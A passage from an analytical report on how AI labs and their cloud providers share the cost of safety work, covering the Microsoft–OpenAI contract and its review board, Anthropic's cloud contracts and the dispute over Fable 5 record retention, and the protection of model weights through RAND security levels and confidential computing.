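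Microsoft (2026) announced those terms on 27 April, and the table compares them with the previous terms. The 20% rates come from press reports. The Decoder reported the rate Microsoft used to pay, and Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, reported the rate OpenAI still pays.

| | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of OpenAI's models on other clouds | Largely barred | Allowed, but products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
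| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, with a way out if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence | 20% of revenue to 2030, whatever the technology achieves, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | About 27% | About 27% |

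*Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market page, described these terms as still current at the end of November 2026. It reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, the first such figure Microsoft has disclosed. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that the agreements brought in $10 billion the next quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue. These sums combine cloud services with OpenAI's revenue payments and don't show what either company spends on safety.

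OpenAI's ties to Microsoft have loosened less in practice than on paper. OpenAI still has to pay a very large amount for Azure, and its products still launch there first. But it can now sell through a rival cloud, which gives it a fallback in any dispute with Microsoft over a tool that both companies need.

### The safety work they share

The best-documented joint safety work is the Deployment Safety Board, a review panel whose processes the two companies set up in 2021. Microsoft described it in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in a product. For each review, teams wrote up how they had identified, measured and limited the risks, drawing on adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then ran its own second review of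 the finished product and could add further safeguards.

Such a board costs little compared with a data centre, and most of the cost is skilled staff time. In its account, Microsoft gives no budget for the board and does not explain how the companies divided the work or the expense. The April 2026 announcement lists data centres, chips and cybersecurity as continuing joint projects but does not mention the board.

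Microsoft appears to have bypassed the board in late 2022. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* described early signs that users in India had encountered Microsoft's new Bing search chatbot months before its Western launch. According to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, as relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's own board of directors, learned of it informally after a meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, recalled that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

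Microsoft had earlier denied to the *New York Times* that the Indian tests used GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had used it after the *New Yorker* article appeared, so that point is fairly well supported. The claim that OpenAI had objected comes from the magazine's reporting. Microsoft's 2023 paper listed GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review, but that passage did not mention India.

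Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased model into Bing. Microsoft says it worked with OpenAI on extensive adversarial testing of the model, then ran many rounds of tests on the Bing product before a limited preview. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could help with the tests while Microsoft decided whether to launch its own product.

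The content filters on Azure are a simpler case, because Microsoft builds and runs them. They use separate models to check customers' requests and the model's answers for harmful content. Microsoft applied them across its service that sells OpenAI's models and also offered customers a related tool, Azure AI Content Safety, that rates the severity of harmful text and images. By 2023 it had turned the same system on by default for Meta's Llama 2.

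These filters therefore have value outside the partnership, like the tool with a second possible buyer in the earlier example. Microsoft can use them with any model it hosts, and it advertises them to business customers as a reason to buy OpenAI's models through Azure. It doesn't need a separate agreement with OpenAI to recover their cost, which Microsoft's 2023 account doesn't state. The filters are only partly a shared tool, and OpenAI contributes by supplying a model with fewer faults for them to catch.

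Joint reporting on malicious users is closer to a tool that needs both the lab and the cloud company. In February 2024 the companies jointly announced that they had identified five groups linked to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that were using OpenAI's services, and OpenAI closed the accounts. Microsoft's security staff already tracked the groups and OpenAI could see what its account holders did, so neither company could easily have matched the two sets of records alone.

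That work also has uses beyond the partnership, since Microsoft sells security products and would track such groups whether or not they used OpenAI's models. The partnership's own costs are for matching records and the legal work behind it. The announcements did not include cost figures.

### What equity and exclusivity protect

Microsoft should be more willing to pay for shared tools because it owns a stake in OpenAI. In the earlier example of a $12 million tool, a cloud provider that owned a fifth of the lab just broke even. With a 27% stake, it would end with $12.7 million and build the tool, but new share sales could eliminate that small margin.

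Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives OpenAI no extra reason to build a tool. OpenAI owns no part of Microsoft, so it would still pay $12 million and collect $10 million. Microsoft's licence could increase that loss. Suppose that access to OpenAI's technology and some of OpenAI's methods let Microsoft get $6 million of the tool's $20 million value without OpenAI's help. An agreement would then add only $14 million, of which OpenAI would get $7 million, and its loss would grow from $2 million to $5 million. On this reasoning, Microsoft should supply most of the shared tools and OpenAI should hold back.

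The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI has a similar effect. If a better filter brought in an extra $10 million of Azure sales, Microsoft would previously have kept $8 million and paid OpenAI $2 million. Now Microsoft would keep it all and OpenAI would get nothing directly, although OpenAI may still care about its reputation among Azure customers. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft matter less than they seem to. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap on those payments, extra revenue makes it pay some of the total sooner but doesn't raise the total.

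OpenAI also has competitive reasons to be careful about sharing safety test results with Microsoft. FTC staff found that cloud providers gained access to their partners' models, development methods, and financial and usage data. One unnamed provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". By June 2026 Microsoft was promoting its own frontier models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) attributes Microsoft's freedom to compete directly with OpenAI to the revised agreement. Adversarial test results show where a model is weak and sometimes how its makers trained it, so a lab could reasonably hesitate to give them to a rival.

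Hesitation of this kind is plausible, but there is little public evidence of it in safety work. None of the accounts above describes OpenAI withholding a test result or a detection method because Microsoft might copy it. Instead, in the disputes in India and before the Bing launch, OpenAI reportedly urged caution and Microsoft went ahead. The board had staff, so its problem was not a lack of money.

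It had no way to make Microsoft wait. Microsoft owned Bing, which gave it the same advantage as the mine's owner in the coal example, though this dispute was over who decided rather than over price. Even if the agreement did require Microsoft to wait, enforcing it would have taken a penalty that OpenAI was prepared to use. In late 2022 Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and was about to make a much larger investment in it. Leaving over a test in one country would have hurt OpenAI far more than Microsoft.

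The scale of the relationship has a similar effect. A $12 million tool would equal about 0.05% of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI in its last financial year, so Microsoft has no reason to risk the partnership to save that much. But OpenAI has just as little reason to end the partnership over a breach of that size. The large stakes therefore protect the partnership as a whole, while its smaller promises depend on goodwill. By Klein and colleagues' argument, known end dates weaken such promises further, and these contracts now contain the dates 2030 and 2032. Microsoft's shares have no end date, which makes this less of a problem.

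Exclusive partners can also bargain over safety commitments unrelated to tools. OpenAI's charter included a promise to stop competing with another developer, and help it, if that developer came close to building artificial general intelligence safely. According to Tech Brew, notes by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, show that he made this promise his main safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, and found as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger meant to fulfill it. If the notes are right, Microsoft's investment protected its supply of models partly by weakening a safety promise OpenAI had made to the public.

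For computers, the evidence favours the protective reading. Microsoft built machines for one customer, OpenAI moved its work onto them, and both earned large sums. That is hard to reconcile with a hold-up problem serious enough to stop joint investment. Equity, exclusivity and strong demand for any spare machines probably all helped, but the available evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. For safety tools the evidence is thinner. Microsoft paid for filters it could use elsewhere, as the theory predicts, and a cheap joint review failed at least once when it stood in the way of a product. This doesn't show that either company spent too little on the review.

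The April 2026 terms should make the two explanations easier to tell apart. If exclusivity made joint safety work worthwhile, the companies should now do less of it, and OpenAI should move towards monitoring that runs on any cloud. If OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft made the joint review easy to ignore, its new freedom to sell elsewhere should make its objections harder to ignore.

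## Anthropic and its cloud providers: one lab spread over several clouds

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three also sell its Claude models to their customers. If one of them refused to cooperate on a safety tool, Anthropic could still use the tool on the other two clouds. OpenAI did not have that option while Azure was its only cloud. But each provider gets only part of the benefit of any tool it pays for, and each also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

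### The contracts

Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from Anthropic's initial public offering. The company filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, and Reuters had obtained a copy by September. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and trading began on 19 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion. Six companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

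The table shows the four largest contracts for rented computing power whose exit terms the press has reported. The draft's figures, the dates and the exit terms come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the newer minimums from the public filing. The newer figure for SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report.

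| Supplier | Draft filing | Public filing | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None reported; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | None reported; shortfall terms similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
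| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Mostly cancelable with 90 days' notice |

The first three amounts are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines, and the SpaceX amount is a maximum. Spread evenly over their terms, the Google and Amazon minimums come to about $27 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $22 billion a year on all its computing power.

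Press totals for all of Anthropic's commitments vary widely because they count different things. Reuters counted at least $518 billion in the draft, about 80% of which cannot be canceled or must be paid regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says that Anthropic blacked out the overall sum in the October filing, and that MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion mixes firm commitments with possible spending. The Tech Portal cites about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases from the amended filing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

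### Security for the supplier, less leverage for the lab

A take-or-pay commitment is a promise to pay for a fixed amount of computing power whether or not the buyer uses it. A similar promise would have protected the press owner in Klein and colleagues' printing example. If the publisher owes $5,500 a day whether or not it uses the press, it gains nothing by threatening to leave, and the owner can safely buy the press.

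Amazon and Google are in the owner's position when they install their own AI chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), because other customers would have to adapt their software to take over the capacity. Anthropic's contracts roughly fit the theory. Its leases of equipment from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, came to about $161.2 billion in the draft, and neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. SpaceX, which supplies Nvidia chips that many AI companies use, accepted a contract that can be ended on 90 days' notice. Joskow found the same tendency in coal contracts. Anthropic's two contracts are a small sample, though, and SpaceX may have had other reasons to allow an easy exit.

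The suppliers still carry some risk. They have to build or buy the capacity first, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) notes that their profit depends on the cost of delivering it. They also depend on the customer being able to pay. Anthropic looks able to for the next year, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale.

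The same promise weakens the lab's position when it wants something extra. Suppose the publisher threatens to stop printing unless the owner adds a safety guard to the press. If the publisher stopped, the owner would still collect $5,500 a day and would save the $1,500 running cost, leaving him $1,500 a day better off than before. If the contract let him rent the idle press to the next-best customer, he would be $3,500 a day better off.

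Anthropic would face this problem if it asked a cloud provider for something the contract didn't mention, such as more detailed security logs. Moving work elsewhere would cost the provider nothing until Anthropic's spending reached the minimum. The way out of the Microsoft contract wouldn't help either, because a company can hardly breach a duty that isn't in the contract. Safety features are therefore best settled before the lab signs, but it can settle only those it already knows it will need.

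Anthropic keeps some bargaining power through its spending above the minimums and its future orders. It expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and other providers would deliver between 2028 and 2031, and Google presumably wants a large part of that. Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, which makes a threat to move more believable. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", and a lab short of compute is in a poor position to turn down machines over a missing feature.

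A shortage of computing power also raises the cost of running a safety tool. While customers want more than Anthropic can supply, an extra misuse filter takes machines away from sales or research. If Anthropic had committed capacity standing idle, the computing power for the filter would be free.

Take-or-pay contracts do little to protect Anthropic from its suppliers. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could reduce, reprice or end its access to computing power. Part of its response is a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which outside companies provide the buildings, electricity and daily operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. This is a step towards vertical integration, and it would leave fewer safety features for a rival to approve.

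### Who watches Claude on another company's platform

Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, and Google and Microsoft sell it through similar services. The three platforms brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), another Reuters report, put the fee at about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. The rate may have risen since then. Anthropic's fees to sales partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase equal to about a third of its cloud sales in that period, though the partners include companies other than the three clouds.

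Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider can police these sales well alone, because the provider controls access to the model and Anthropic knows best what misuse of Claude looks like. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools*, when a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) processes the data inside its own systems. AWS also offers a separate service that Anthropic operates and that handles data outside those systems. On Google's platform, according to Google Cloud, Google supplies the machines, balances the load and applies the customer's access rules.

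In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an American export control directive. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with guardrails for general sale, three days earlier. AWS controlled access to the models on Bedrock, so Anthropic could not switch them off there itself.

Some of the safeguards come with the model. When a request triggers Fable's guardrails, Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, written just before Fable returned to Bedrock, AWS's security chief Amy Herzog says that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, worked with Anthropic to improve those protections. This is direct evidence that a cloud provider contributed skilled labour to a lab's safeguards, though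 Herzog doesn't give a cost.

Guardrails check requests as they arrive. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can span many tasks, sessions and accounts, so someone has to store and compare the exchanges. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days only if an automated classifier has flagged it, and eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days.

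### The dispute over Fable's records

Many corporate customers had been using Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which automated systems check each exchange and then discard it. With Fable 5, Anthropic required exchanges to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, including those of the three cloud providers. Anthropic told zero-retention customers, whether they used Claude directly or through a cloud, that they would have to turn on storage before using Fable 5. AWS blocks requests from zero-retention accounts to any model that requires storage.

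AWS warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary once they opted in, according to the launch announcement quoted by TomAnthony in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*. InfoQ described a rule that companies could use to forbid data sharing across all their AWS accounts, with exceptions for approved uses. Microsoft, which also sells Claude, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to CNA's *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which cited The Verge. Anthropic could keep exchanges for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them as breaking its rules.

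For banks and law firms, the burden was mainly legal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that adding Anthropic as another company trusted with their data meant notifying their own customers, reworking contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material.

The platforms bore costs too. AWS promotes Bedrock by promising that AWS staff have no access to customers' data, but it had to make an exception for this model and turn some buyers away. At the 2025 fee, $100 of lost Claude sales would cost the cloud provider about $16 and Anthropic $84, before subtracting what each saves by not serving the customer. If the customer chose another developer's model on the same platform, the provider could recover its fee, but Anthropic would recover nothing. It is reasonable that Anthropic carried most of the loss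 because it set the policy, but AWS had to accept a smaller loss for a safeguard it had not designed.

Anthropic warned beforehand, in a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The article adds that OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. This is a familiar kind of free-riding, because part of the benefit of catching attackers goes to their victims, while a lab that stores less data can win the customers who object to data retention.

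How much revenue the policy cost is unclear. The newsletter thezvi cites Anthropic's discussion of the retention problem on page 49 of the S-1 and lists the problem among several reasons for slower growth in the third quarter, along with unpopular versions of Claude Opus and strong competition from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter. Fable's withdrawal in June makes the policy's effect harder to measure, since some customers may have left because they could not get the model.

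On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement that the company had designed with more than 100 customers and the three cloud providers. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. For about 12 weeks, Anthropic gave up those customers' stored records, which it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. An early version of the new system came out on 23 November, and the 30-day period remains. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that corporate customers can now hold the records themselves.

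| | 30-day policy of June 2026 | New system, for customers who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Outside the customer's control | In the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys |
| Who looks for patterns | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs |
| Who examines a flagged exchange | Anthropic | The customer's staff; Anthropic gets an alert but cannot see the related data |
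| Main cost to the customer | Legal and contract work | Storage fees and staff time for alerts |

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system. The cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading and moving the records, so it earns a little from the safeguard. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial". The larger expense is probably staff, since Help Net Security notes that the customer now needs people to handle the queue of alerts. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Metz's article gives the development cost or says who pays for the computing power the scans use.

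A bank's own staff can judge quickly whether an odd request came from a colleague or a thief with a stolen password, and they may lawfully read documents that Anthropic's staff may not. But the new design also has drawbacks. If the customer is the abuser, it receives the warning, and Anthropic has to decide what to do without reading the exchange. A thief who uses credentials from several companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how its software would combine those parts, although comparing accounts was one of the original reasons for storing data.

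The resistance in this case came from customers and, indirectly, a competitor. There is no public sign that Amazon, Google or Microsoft used the dispute to demand better terms from Anthropic, as hold-up theory suggests they could. All three were also losing sales, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

### Whether several clouds make shared tools easier to fund

In the earlier example of a tool that costs $12 million and is worth $20 million, a lab that sold everything through one cloud would collect only $10 million and wouldn't build it. Anthropic made 52% of its sales outside the three clouds in the first half of 2026. If the tool's value is proportional to sales, Anthropic can get $10.4 million without anyone's consent. It then gets half of the remaining $9.6 million, for a total of $15.2 million, so it builds the tool. If it had to spend $1 million in advance on adapting the tool to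 each cloud, the total cost would rise to $15 million and Anthropic would gain only $0.2 million.

In this example, direct sales matter more than the number of clouds. If Anthropic sold everything through three clouds of equal size and customers never moved between them, it would bargain over three smaller sums and still collect only $10 million in total. Selling through several clouds improves its position only if a provider that refuses the tool would lose customers to one that accepts it. Companies that keep their data with one provider may not move easily.

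Each provider has less incentive to pay for a tool when Anthropic's sales are spread over several clouds. If three providers each handle a third of Anthropic's cloud sales, the tool creates $3.2 million of value on each platform. No provider would pay the tool's full $12 million cost for that, even if it could keep all of the value, and one that paid part of the cost would be helping two rivals. Anthropic therefore has reason to pay for most of the tools that work on every cloud, while the providers pay for connecting them.

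Shareholdings offset this slightly. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, by Bloomberg's calculation, so it gains a little even when Claude sells better on Google's cloud. In the case of one provider building for one lab, a 9% stake raises the provider's return from $10 million to $10.9 million, which is still less than the cost. With Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI, the return was enough to cover the cost.

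The companies' actions on Fable are broadly consistent with this reasoning. Anthropic designed one system to work the same way on all three clouds, and customers can store the records with whichever provider they already use. AWS's retention controls serve OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so AWS could expect to keep using them whatever happened to either partner. The work of AWS's red team is harder to explain, because a safer Fable also helps Google and Microsoft sell it. AWS may have judged that getting the model back on Bedrock was worth the engineers' time, and its parent company had a stake in Anthropic to protect.

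Software that reads stored records is the easiest to reuse across clouds, since every provider can store text. Protection that depends on the chip has to work separately on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD hardware, and Anthropic cannot move a feature of Amazon's chips to Google's data centres. For chip-dependent tools, including some of the protection for model weights, a lab with several clouds may have to negotiate with each supplier almost as if that supplier were its only one.

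## Protecting model weights in rented data centres

A lab can encrypt the model weights it keeps in storage, but a chip needs them unencrypted to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs considered them too immature for AI models.

In a rented data centre, another company owns the chip that processes the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that on an ordinary machine anyone with enough control can read the weights while the model runs, including the cloud provider's administrators and anyone with physical access to the machine. A lab cannot remove this risk by vetting its own employees.

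### Who controls what

| Company | Protections that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Lab | Rules on which employees can reach the weights, approval by a second person, review of the code that handles the weights, monitoring of its own systems |
| Cloud provider | Guards and locks at the building, checks on its staff, security of the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among customers), limits on what its administrators can see |
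| Chip maker | Memory that other software on the machine cannot read, encrypted links between chips, a secret key in the hardware that proves the chip's identity, resistance to tampering |

The lab's own share of the work is the cheapest to start on. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argued that even young labs without a large company's resources can require employees to ask a colleague for temporary access to critical systems. Anthropic (2026) lists this rule among the controls on its policy page, along with decoy weights that reveal intruders, and neither needs a supplier's help.

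In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic (2025) wrote that for now it would rely on its compute providers "to maintain security at the physical datacenter and in hypervisor software". A lab cannot easily check this work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a cloud provider keeps its administrators away from customers' data. Amazon designed its Nitro System to give its own administrators no access to that data, wrote the guarantee into its service terms and had a third party examine the design.

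### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, gave labs and governments a common scale that ranks protection by the strongest attacker a lab should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
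| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and other leading hacking institutions |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare an SL5 attack to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

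Under the draft, the most valuable models would be kept in "weight enclaves". Each enclave would occupy a single building, run only approved code and have a physical limit on how much data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these requirements may make training one model across several sites infeasible. A lab that runs the same model on three clouds would need at least three enclaves.

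Much of the work has to begin years ahead, because shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre and chip makers need years to develop security features. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab has to approach chip makers while they are designing a chip, because it cannot influence the design afterwards. The lab therefore has to know early what it will need, as it does with long cloud contracts.

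The only public cost estimate is rough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed in 2025 that the American government spend two to three years developing the necessary tools and start with small pilot sites. Full-scale SL5 data centres would then cost tens of billions of dollars. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would lead construction, and the government would own the sites. Nevo doesn't separate the price of the security from the price of the data centre, so the estimate is little help in working out how much extra a lab would pay.

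He also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is already enough to build SL5 sites that only run finished models. The two positions are compatible because these sites would be considerably less useful, with limited connections, fixed software and few people inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A lab that wants to train models and change its software every week would still lack a workable design.

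### How a machine proves what it is running

Confidential computing reduces the number of people whom the lab has to trust. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor seals off part of the machine, known as a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never holds.
2. As the sealed part starts, a security component computes a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. Changed software produces a different fingerprint.
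3. The component signs the fingerprints with a secret key tied to the hardware. Anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer.
4. The machine sends the signed record to a key server that the lab trusts. Engineers call this remote attestation.
5. The key server compares the fingerprints with those of the software that the lab has approved. If they match, it releases the key to the weights.
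6. The sealed part decrypts the weights and runs the model.

On NVIDIA's recent chips, the graphics processor (GPU) supplies its own proof, and the hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU.

Attestation also changes what a lab and a cloud provider can put in a contract. In the earlier example, a fixed price on delivery could prevent hold-up only if a court could tell a working tool from a poor one. With attestation, the lab can check which software each machine is running before it releases a key, without relying on a court. But the record does not cover the site's guards, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the provider must still guarantee that nobody has leaked the hardware's secret key.

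According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the 2024 RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5. The recommendation has three conditions: the sealed environment must resist physical attacks, it must create and store the encryption key itself, and its code must be fixed, audited and signed in advance. Today's chips do not meet the first condition. Thiergart and colleagues note that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection.

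Some AI chips lack confidential computing, so they cannot shield data from the machine that hosts them. In 2025 Anthropic addressed this with a small program, the loader, which runs on its own isolated virtual machine and is the only software allowed to see decrypted weights. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure server has signed. This lets Anthropic change its other software daily without putting the weights at risk. The design still depends on the provider's hypervisor, so Anthropic asked chip designers to build confidential computing into their products.

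The 2025 paper on this subject is the clearest published example of a lab and a supplier working together on weight protection, but the supplier was a security contractor. No cloud provider or chip maker is listed as a co-author, although the design depends on both. Other companies have since used its ideas. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* cites the paper for the principle that attestation should work in both directions, and describes shipping a model as an encrypted package that stays unreadable until the destination passes attestation.

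### What suppliers sell and who pays to use it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing. Google also offers it with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Labs also resell it to their own customers. The AI company Cohere sells Model Vault Encrypted, which, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, keeps a customer's prompts and answers hidden even from the company that operates the machines.

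The protection slows the machines down. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in output on H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank as the workload grew. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer Blackwell B200 chips with the protection on and off, using the same machine and disks.

| Use | Output lost on Blackwell | Loss per $1 billion of rented computing |
|---|---|---|
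| Running a model, software well configured | 1–3% | $10–30 million |
| Running a model, standard software or unfavourable workload | 30–40% | $300–400 million |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% | $100–130 million |

Most of the large slowdown comes from how software sends commands to the GPU. Each command from the processor passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test program that sent about 181 commands per step, the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long, but only 4% longer when the program bundled the commands into one package. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and the hardware has to encrypt all that traffic.

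Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and tested a single machine. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. Comparing the same machine in two states is still a fair way to measure the slowdown, and Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found losses of roughly similar size on the older chip.

The lab bears most of this cost. It rents machines by the hour, so if a machine produces 12% less, the lab loses 12% of what it paid. The cloud provider collects the same rent for each machine either way, and may rent out more of them.

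### What the labs have promised

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. The companies' promises on protecting weights are limited. Nevo reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only security level 2 (SL2) for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He also read OpenAI's framework at the time as naming no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

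Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company will maintain its existing ASL-3 protections (the third tier of its own scale), or better ones, whatever other developers do. For the whole industry, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could do the work of whole research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally, but it has made separate commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations. These conditional commitments work like the pledge in the five-firm example, where nobody gains by refusing to pay.

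Even if every lab signed up, they could not reach SL4 by themselves, because RAND's condition on physical attacks depends on chips that manufacturers do not yet sell and buildings that most labs do not own. Anthropic's standard is narrower. Since May 2025 it has excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's data centre, where the safeguards might differ.

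The dependence is becoming more visible as Anthropic leases and equips more sites itself. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) lists security improvements and aims to achieve a strong majority of them by July 2027. On 19 October it added goals for the security of data-centre sites and the underlying machines, citing its own data-centre construction. Under the policy, these are public goals rather than hard commitments.

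### Which protections are short of money

Hold-up theory predicts that suppliers will be more willing to pay for protections they can sell to many customers than for those that only one lab can use.

| Investment | Who else could use it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines | Any customer with private data | Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell them |
| Confidential computing in GPUs | Any buyer of the chip | NVIDIA sells it in H100 and Blackwell chips |
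| Software that cuts the slowdown | Anyone who runs models on those chips | Patches, tested on several models |
| Loader and code-signing for one lab's models | Hardly anyone, apart from the general design | Anthropic was building its own in 2025 |
| Chips that resist physical attack | In principle any buyer, in practice few | Gaps remain in commercial AI chips |
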